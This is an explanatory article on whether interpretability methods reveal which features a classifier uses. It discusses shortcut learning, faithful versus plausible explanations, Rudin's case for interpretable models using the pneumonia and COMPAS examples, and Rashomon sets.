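# Can interpretability methods show which features a model uses?

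## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Much of it deals with classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia, and photographs into wolf or dog. A classifier can sort inputs correctly for reasons that have little to do with the categories, and its users may not find out until they give it a new kind of input. Researchers have therefore developed methods meant to show which properties of an input a model uses.

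A modern classifier learns its decision rule from examples that people have labelled. Its developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers (the parameters). A training procedure then repeatedly runs the examples through the model, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to make the loss smaller. The loss depends only on how the outputs compare with the labels, so any pattern in the inputs that predicts the label will reduce it, whether or not a person would accept the pattern as a reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many failures of neural networks to the fact that training settles on any feature good enough to separate the classes in the available data.

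A feature is a property that a model's output may depend on. It can be an input, such as a patient's age, a word or a region of pixels, or a concept represented inside the model. The internal sense has become common in work on large neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, defines a feature as a structure among the model's internal values that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour connected with it. A discriminating feature is one a classifier uses to tell classes apart. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is associated with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the data and the world, so a particular model might not use a spurious feature even if it is present in every training example.

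### Two rules with the same score

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of wolves and half of dogs, and sets 200 of them aside as a test set. Every wolf stands in snow and every dog stands on grass. A rule that outputs "wolf" whenever the picture contains snow would score 200 out of 200 on the test set, and so would a rule that outputs "wolf" whenever the animal has a wolf's shape.

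To tell the two rules apart, the developer needs pictures that show a dog with snow or a wolf without it. A larger test set from the same source would not help, because the two rules give the same output on every picture in it. A finer measure, such as separate error rates for wolves and dogs, would not help either, because any score computed only from outputs and labels must be the same for both rules. The table adds a third rule, which outputs "wolf" only if the picture has both snow and a wolf's shape.

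| Picture | Snow rule | Shape rule | Snow-and-shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Dog on grass | dog | dog | dog |
| Wolf on grass | dog | wolf | dog |
| Dog in snow | wolf | dog | dog |

On a new test set of 50 wolves on grass and 50 dogs in snow, the snow rule scores 0%, the shape rule 100% and the snow-and-shape rule 50%.

Geirhos and colleagues ran a version of this with a real network, training it to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to use location. At least three rules fit the original data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels,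 since the moons were smaller. Each wrong rule needs its own altered test, so a tester must have some idea of what to vary. Varying the size of the objects, for example, would expose pixel counting. The learned rule also depended on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in an image, could not have used the location shortcut.

Models trained for practical purposes have done the same sort of thing, for instance by picking up marks on X-rays that identify the hospital.

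### Correlation, decodability and reliance

People who say that a model "uses" snow may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs different evidence.

They may mean that snow correlates with the model's output in a particular collection of pictures. In the original test set, this correlation is perfect for the shape rule, because every picture that the rule labels "wolf" contains snow, even though the rule ignores snow.

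Researchers who say a model uses a feature, such as snow in a picture, may mean that the feature can be decoded from the model's internals. A neural network computes its output through a series of intermediate values, and a researcher can train a small second model, a probe, to predict from those values whether the picture contains snow. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the computation, but later steps may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models on a task in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Their probes still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, roughly as often as with models trained on ordinary data.

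Or they may mean that the model relies on snow: change the snow, hold the rest of the picture fixed, and the output changes. A deliberate change of this kind is an intervention. Put grass behind the same wolf and the snow rule switches from "wolf" to "dog", while the shape rule does not move. In symbols, write *f* for the model, *s* for the feature and *r* for everything else in the input. The model relies on the feature at that input if some other value *s′* gives

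*f*(*s′*, *r*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *r*).

For a concept represented inside a network the definition is the same, except that the researcher overwrites internal values and not pixels.

Under this definition, two models that agreed on every possible input, including wolves on grass, would rely on exactly the same input features. They could still differ in their internal steps, but only interventions on internal values could reveal that difference. Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one through features that generalise and the other through brittle shortcuts. That is right if "behaviour" means outputs on a test set, not on every possible input.

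Reliance can also vary from one input to the next. If the snow-and-shape rule is applied to a wolf in snow, changing either the background or the animal flips the output, but if it is applied to a dog on grass, changing only one of them has no effect. Someone who tested only dogs on grass, changing one feature at a time, would conclude that the rule relies on neither. The result can also depend on what replaces the feature. Snow can be replaced with grass, bare rock or a grey rectangle, and a model may respond differently to each.

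For a model as a whole, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, offer a single number. They replace the feature's value in each example with the value from another, randomly chosen example, which keeps the overall mix of values but destroys any connection with the label. Their measure, "model reliance", is a ratio:

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) ÷ (expected loss on the original data).

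A value of 1 means that scrambling leaves the model's loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. Suppose that 5% of the wolves stand on grass and 5% of the dogs stand in snow. The snow rule then has an error rate of 5%. Scrambling the backgrounds raises this to 50%, so the rule's reliance on snow is 10. A shape rule that has a 5% error rate for some other reason, such as blurred pictures, stays at 5% after scrambling, so its reliance on snow is 1.

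The ratio measures only how much a feature contributes to accuracy, but a feature can affect the output without making it more accurate. For example, a rule might output "wolf" for odd file numbers, even though the numbers are unrelated to the animals. Scrambling the numbers changes about half of the outputs but leaves the error rate at 50%. The ratio is therefore 1, even though the rule relies only on the file number by the definition above.

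### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

There are two broad ways to find out what a model relies on. The more direct is to read the model itself, which is possible if the model is interpretable, meaning that its computation is simple or structured enough for a person to follow. If the whole rule is "output wolf when more than 40% of the lower half of the picture is white", a reader can see, without testing altered photographs, that the model doesn't use the animal's shape. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2021) describes such models as constrained, in ways specific to their field of use, to make their computations easier to understand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of using them.

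A black box is a model whose computation is secret or too complex for a person to follow. Rudin uses the term for both cases, while Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) separate them in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. With a proprietary model, outsiders cannot see the function. A deep neural network usually exists as code that its owner can inspect line by line, but its millions or billions of parameters make the computation nearly impossible to follow in practice. The difference matters a great deal for testing whether a model relies on a feature, because a researcher with the code can intervene on internal values, while an outsider can only change inputs and watch outputs.

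Post-hoc explanation of a black box uses a separate procedure to produce an account of the model after training. The account may be a score for each input feature, a sentence in English, or a simpler model that imitates the original. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that such an imitation must be imperfect, because if it matched the black box exactly, one could use it in place of the black box. So when an explanation looks wrong, users have difficulty telling whether the error is in the model or in the explanation.

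Post-hoc explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output ("the model labelled this picture a wolf because of the snow"), while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all inputs. Local explanations are easier to produce for a complicated model, but even a correct one can badly mislead readers about other inputs. Under the snow-and-shape rule, for example, a correct explanation of the output for a dog on grass does not apply to a wolf in snow.

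### Competing meanings of "interpretability"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature and concluded that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, even though researchers regularly claimed it for their models. Lipton sorted the existing uses of the term into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else one can learn from the model.

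Transparency can mean three things. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every step from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. There was no comparable guarantee for deep networks. A person who wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow can find out from a simulatable model, and often from a decomposable one. Algorithmic transparency doesn't answer that question, because a solution can be unique and still might rely on snow.

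These distinctions make it hard to call whole families of models interpretable. Lipton notes that nobody can simulate a linear model with a very large number of inputs, and that the weights have no clear meaning when the inputs are heavily engineered. A deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a clearly labeled weight can be misread. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The weight correctly describes what the model computes, but it doesn't reliably show how vaccination affects flu risk.

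Lipton's post-hoc group includes verbal explanations, visualisations, local explanations and explanations by example, which show the user the training cases that the model represents as most similar to the input. These methods differ in how much they reveal about which features the model uses. For example, an explanation by example for a wolf in snow might show five more wolves in snow, which would fit the snow rule and the shape rule equally well.

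Researchers still do not agree on vocabulary in 2026. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* finds no formal definition of "interpretability" or "explainability" and notes that many researchers use the words interchangeably. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, use "interpretability" for matters of a model's structure and "explainability" for the link between that structure and what people already know about the subject. They hold that explanation requires some interpretation first. Finding that the output depends on bright pixels in the lower half of the picture would be interpretation, and identifying those pixels as snow would be explanation. Both interpretation and explanation can come from the model's design or from later analysis. Rudin, by contrast, uses "explaining" to mean post-hoc work on a black box, which she argues against.

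### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that the confusion is dangerous. If someone explained an output of the snow rule by the animal's long muzzle, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation is that there is snow in the picture, which sounds like a poor reason to call something a wolf. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge may take the explanation of a risk score as an accurate account of how the model produced it.

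People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task better does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

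They apply the same standard to models designed to be readable, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Checking a one-line snow rule is trivial because the line is the entire computation. The answer is less obvious when the readable part sits inside a larger network. Some researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether that explanation was faithful.

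Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful for every model and input. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will not match the model on some inputs. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. For example, a method might describe the wolf classifier correctly on pictures with plain backgrounds but incorrectly on pictures with cluttered ones. It could still be useful to someone who knew where it was accurate.

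## What can be checked by reading an interpretable model?

Rudin argued for interpretable models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019. An interpretable model, like the one-line snow rule, is its own faithful explanation. A black box needs a second model to explain it. If the second model always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. Where the two models differ, the second is wrong about the black box. Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, so users cannot trust the explanations and therefore, Rudin argues, cannot trust the black box either.

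Rudin adds that two models can produce nearly the same outputs from different features. Most models that predict recidivism (whether someone released from jail will be arrested again) use age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied. An explanation model could therefore imitate such a model fairly well by using race. Its explanation would be "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black," even though the original model does not take race as an input.

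The second point is stronger. A user can run both models on a case to see whether their outputs differ, but if the outputs agree, the comparison can't reveal that the explanation uses the wrong feature.

One reply to Rudin is that many explanations are meant to describe only part of a model's behavior. A loan applicant may only want to know whether the bank's model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. The bank can change that figure, run the model again and give an exactly correct answer. That answer could not replace the model, so an explanation can be completely correct even when the black box is still needed.

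Discussing the loan example, Rudin objects that such answers are not enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and an official who knows something that isn't in the database still can't tell how much weight to give it. Rudin accepts that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier, can show which parts it leaves out, but they don't show what it does with the rest. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin would call many post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

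The argument is a reason not to treat an imitation as evidence of which features a model uses, but it doesn't rule out correct answers to narrow questions. Interpretable models still have a large advantage, because a person reading a short model sees every feature in it, including those a tester would not have thought to vary.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system assigns each feature a small whole number of points and adds them up. Criminologists and doctors have long written these by hand. Rudin traces them back at least to a 1928 parole model that gave people points for being, among other things, a "ne'er do well". Here is an invented example that predicts arrest at two points or more:

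| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | +2 |
| Aged 40 or over | −1 |
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | a further +1 |

Sex is not in the table, so changing a person's sex cannot change the prediction. Age can change the total by three points and prior arrests by two. A 30-year-old with five prior arrests has two points, and removing one arrest reverses the prediction. A 20-year-old has two points from age alone, so prior arrests raise the total without affecting the prediction. A judge can see that the seriousness of the current charge does not affect the total, and can decide how to allow for it.

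A training procedure can produce such a table from data if it penalises length. Rudin writes the general problem as choosing the model that minimises

(fraction of training examples misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

If λ is 0.01, the procedure adds a term only when it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. For scoring systems, Rudin replaces the first part with the loss used in logistic regression and restricts the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10. This restriction makes the problem much harder to solve, but rounding the weights of an ordinary regression instead tends to give inaccurate models.

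### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules. As *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) describes, one applies them in order until a rule fits, and that rule gives the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that produced this list from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

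1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A reader can work out what the list relies on for any defendant by changing one feature at a time.

| Defendant | Rule that fits | Prediction | Features that can reverse it alone |
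|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 19, no priors | 1 | arrest | age, sex |
| Man, 19, five priors | 1 | arrest | none |
| Woman, 20, three priors | 4 | no arrest | age, sex, priors |
| Woman, 21, three priors | 2 | arrest | age, priors |

Sex matters only for people aged 18 to 20 with three priors or fewer. The list's prediction for a woman with three priors also changes from "no arrest" to "arrest" on her 21st birthday. Few people would defend that as a principle, and a reader can find it by working through the list by hand.

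The second row shows that the rule a person meets can be a poor guide to which features the prediction depends on. The 19-year-old man with five priors meets rule 1, so his age and sex appear to be the reason for his prediction. But a woman of the same age and record would get the same prediction from rule 3, and he would still get it from rule 1 if he had no priors.

Angelino and colleagues point out that every rule list is a decision tree and that every decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list. In a tree, each answer to a question leads to another question or to a prediction. Suppose the first question in the tree version of this list is whether the person has more than three priors. The 19-year-old now gets "arrest" at once, apparently because of his record. The two versions compute the same function but suggest different reasons for the same output. To check which features a prediction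 relies on, a reader follows the person's path through the tree. Changing only a feature that isn't tested on that path cannot change the output, but for a feature that is tested, the reader has to follow the other branch to see whether the output changes.

CORELS also proves that its list has the lowest possible sum of error and length penalty. As it builds a list, it calculates the lowest sum that any completion could reach. If that is worse than the best list found so far, it discards the partial list and all its completions. On the Broward data this took under a minute, according to Rudin. The proof covers only rule lists made from the candidate conditions and their performance on the training data. Angelino and colleagues warn that the models are predictive, not causal, so people can't use them to make policy.

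### Additive models

Sharp cut-offs such as the 21st birthday suit some features badly. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Suppose the model predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The features x1 to xn are measurements such as age and temperature, and b0 is a constant that sets the average risk. The function g turns a probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), so that contributions can be added without taking the probability below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

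In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death. The height of a feature's curve at a patient's value is the amount that the feature adds to the log odds of death, and each added point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. If every other feature contributes zero, a 40-year-old's risk is about 8% and an 86-year-old's is about 14%. A curve that stayed at zero would mean that the model ignored the feature.

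Caruana and colleagues' model also includes ten terms for pairs of features, drawn as heat maps. One of them combines age with cancer, so fully checking how the model uses age requires reading that heat map as well as the age curve.

An oddly shaped curve can reveal facts about the data. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120, and when the researchers investigated, they found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered normal rates as 0.

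### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which patients to admit. Hospitals would admit patients at high risk of dying and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. Another system on the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

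The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor. When the researchers asked about the rule, the doctors thought it probably reflected a real pattern in the records, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that the asthmatics died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

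A test set could not have exposed the problem, because the patients in it had received the same care, so low risk scores for asthmatics were counted as correct. The model used asthma as a shortcut, just as the image classifier used the snow behind the wolves.

The project's members chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct a network's handling of asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns they had not found. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

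Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk for patients with the condition. They describe two possible repairs, setting the asthma term to zero or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but do not report putting an edited model into use. Setting the term to zero only stops asthma from counting in a patient's favour. Redrawing it requires a number from outside the data, because the records contain little evidence of how asthmatics fare without intensive care. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less predictable than either repair, since related features such as chronic lung disease could take over part of its effect.

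The other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana (2022) also lists heart disease, and says the same model would be good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and the asthma pattern is correct for that purpose. The asthma graph shows that the model uses asthma and in which direction, but whether the model should use it depends on the decision being made. It took doctors to see that the pattern was a problem for treatment decisions.

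### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, and its owner, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps the calculation secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County and fitted its own model to them. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes this model, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The model used each defendant's race, age, sex, prior offences, charge grade and whether they had reoffended within two years to predict whether COMPAS had given them a medium or high score. The weight on being black was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6. ProPublica reported this as black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score, and wrote that the test had "isolated the effect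 of race".

But ProPublica also reported that race is not among the 137 questions behind Northpointe's scores. If so, changing only a defendant's race could not change the score. The fitted model's weight on race must then reflect something correlated with race that the model omits or represents badly.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, propose that much of the apparent effect of race in ProPublica's analysis is due to age. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Rudin and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of age from the lowest raw score at each age, assuming that people with those scores had nothing else adding to their risk. The lowest score fell by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, then by 0.033 per year up to about 50, and more slowly after that. Black defendants in the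 data were younger (median age 27, versus 33 for white defendants), so a regression that uses three age bands and ignores the decline within each one could attribute part of the effect of age to race.

They then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race made little difference. With boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, the typical error was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it, and the gap was smaller for the three other methods. For each model that used race, they found one that did not and was nearly as accurate. They concluded that an accurate imitation of COMPAS that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses it. In an earlier reply to ProPublica, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016) had also concluded that ProPublica's report failed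 to show racial bias in COMPAS.

Rudin and colleagues also suggest, with less evidence, that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Their data lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, some of which may correlate with race. An imitation that omits race also can't establish what COMPAS leaves out, for the same reason that ProPublica's imitation couldn't establish what COMPAS uses. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their reconstruction.

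Even Northpointe's published formula did not settle how COMPAS uses age. The company's guide for practitioners multiplies age by a fixed weight, which would make the relationship between age and score linear, but Rudin and colleagues found a nonlinear one. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company's reply that the formula was a "clearly informal description". There was a similar argument over COMPAS's 137 questions. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of them concern defendants' needs and play no part in the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26.

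None of this affects ProPublica's finding about errors, which depends only on the scores and the later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018 preprint) describes a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who found a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. Because the model was secret, he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score, so he couldn't get the decision changed.

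With the CORELS list, a defendant can check whether an error in his record changes the prediction. If a clerk records four priors instead of three, the prediction changes for a 30-year-old but not for a 19-year-old man. He can also see without running a regression that the list does not use race, because no rule mentions it. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Broward data, but this does not settle whether interpretable models can generally match black boxes. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend the list for actual use, but they value it because people can see what it computes and criticise it.

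### Proxies, correlated inputs and long models

A rule that doesn't use race can still have unequal effects across races. In their 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues tested the simplest model they could think of, which predicts arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for everyone else. Its false-positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false-negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. Age is correlated with race in this population, which a reader can't learn from the rule without data on the people to whom it will apply. The same is true of the COMPAS question about how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, which Rudin and colleagues call a proxy for socioeconomic status.

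Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If a risk score uses both prior arrests and prior charges, and the two counts are always equal in the data, then weights of 2 and 0 give the same scores as weights of 0 and 2, or 5 and −3. Someone who reads the last pair may conclude that extra charges make a person safer. The −3 correctly describes how the score would change if charges rose while arrests stayed the same, but the data include nobody whose counts differ, and training could just as easily have produced another pair. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining may change their model's curves for the other features.

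Their second model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For one high-risk patient, the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever, in the past year, in the past six months and in the past three months. Together they tripled the odds of readmission. A stay in the past three months also adds to the other three counts, so nobody can vary that count alone, and the separate contributions have little meaning. A reader would do better to treat the four terms as one feature, recent and frequent hospital stays.

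That model also has 4,456 terms. No doctor will read them all, so Caruana and colleagues present three patients with the six terms that raised each one's risk most. The display shows the exact numbers that the model adds up, so in this respect it is better than a post-hoc estimate. But it is still a selection, and the researchers say that six terms can't give a full explanation and that the number relevant to a patient is often below 100. Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven items at once, so hardly anyone could hold in mind the full explanation for a patient with 80 relevant terms, even though the model makes it available.

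### Do readers notice mistakes?

Reading even a short model is a useful check only if people notice what is wrong with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants, recruited online in the first two experiments, were probably typical of people with no training in statistics.

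In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had help from a linear model, and a fifth had no model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the model's predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test were the same in all four groups. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

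People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they were no more inclined to follow the model than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it would have helped, because the model was more accurate on average than the participants.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high for an apartment the researchers had made up, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. On the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the United States, gave the same pattern.

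The researchers suspected that seeing the weights distracted people from the strange layout, and two more experiments support this. In one, participants estimated the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

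These results are evidence against the idea that showing people a model is enough to make them catch its errors. They are much weaker evidence against reading a model to find out which features it uses, because the people who saw the short model understood it better. The task also differed from the one in the pneumonia project, where researchers and doctors had time to question a single rule and knew enough medicine to find it strange. The participants here judged one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model.

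## Can an interpretable model match a black box, and would it use the same features?

The CORELS rule list made about as many errors as COMPAS in Broward County, but that is a single comparison. Many researchers have assumed that an interpretable model will usually be less accurate than a black box. The statistician Leo Breiman argued this in an influential 2001 paper and called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

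In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman was probably thinking only of weak kinds of simple model. A linear model must change the risk score by the same amount for every year of age, although the risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve and stay readable. Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses splits by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best tree overall. Programs can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

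Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give an example from lending. The credit-scoring company FICO released data with 23 features for a competition in explaining black boxes, whose organisers thought that no accurate interpretable model existed. An eight-layer neural network predicted who would default with 72.2% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for boosted trees, 73.1% for logistic regression and 73.8% for an interpretable additive model. A single decision tree with seven endpoints, which took 8.1 seconds to find, reached about 72%. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one test sample to the next, so the models performed about equally well.

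### The Rashomon set

Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people describe the same crime differently. Rudin thinks this effect removes the Occam dilemma, because if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. Take a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees up to seven questions deep. Write *L*(*f*) for the average loss of a model *f* on the training data, and *f\** for the model in *F* with the lowest loss. For a tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

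{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f\**) + θ }.

If the best tree misclassifies 28% of loan applicants and θ is 0.05, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 33%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in *F* that belong to the set.

A large set doesn't have to contain a simple model, so the researchers add two assumptions. First, every model in *F* is within some small distance δ of a simpler model, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. Second, a small change in outputs makes only a small change in loss. Suppose we pick as many good models as possible that are all more than 2δ apart. Each has a simple model within δ of it, which must be nearly as good. Because the picks are more than 2δ apart, no simple model can be within δ of two of them. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as picks, and a larger Rashomon set has room for more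 picks.

The argument depends heavily on the first assumption, that simple models lie close to the complex ones. If simple models were instead scattered through *F* at random, and 1% of *F* were good, 500 simple models would include a good one more than 99% of the time. But even the largest ratios that Semenova and colleagues measured were around 10⁻³⁷ percent, and at that ratio it would take more than 10³⁹ simple models to have the same chance.

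Their experiments used 38 public datasets, nearly all of them tables, and five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling seven-level decision trees, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Whenever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about five points of one another. The algorithms sometimes also performed alike on datasets with small ratios. The researchers suggest that correlated features may have made some ratios look too small.

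*Interpretable Machine Learning* turns this into a rule of thumb that if several standard algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model with similar accuracy may exist. The test is easy to run, but it only indicates that searching for such a model is worthwhile. A tolerance of five percentage points in accuracy is also generous. It could mean 500 more mistakes in 10,000 loan decisions, and a lender might reasonably prefer the more accurate model.

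### Noise, images and language

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why Rashomon ratios, the fraction of models in a class that perform close to the best, are often large. Outcomes such as rearrest are noisy, in that two people with identical records may behave differently. Noise makes a model's training score a worse guide to its score on new data, so complex models tend to learn accidents of the sample. When people notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models, which has a larger Rashomon ratio.

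Rudin still held this view in August 2026. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin says that the data on many loan, criminal-risk and healthcare problems are too noisy to support complex models. Rudin's experience began with New York's power grid, where some records dated from the 1880s. A black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the engineers could read them and find problems in the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes.

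That story is good evidence that readable models help people repair data, but weaker evidence that simple models predict better from the same data, because the data improved in the process. Rudin's 2025 essay describes the more direct comparison as a tie, in which boosting and support vector machines (another complex method) did no better than logistic regression.

The claim is weakest for raw images and open-ended language. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both, and attributes this to the problems being "non-noisy". Whether a picture contains a chair is not random, so the label has no noise that would make simple and complex models perform alike. Simple models are also unlikely to come close to complex ones here, because a single pixel gives almost no information about whether there is a chair. A scoring system with ten rows, each for one pixel, would be useless.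 Semenova and colleagues similarly warn that their measurements with decision trees may not apply to images.

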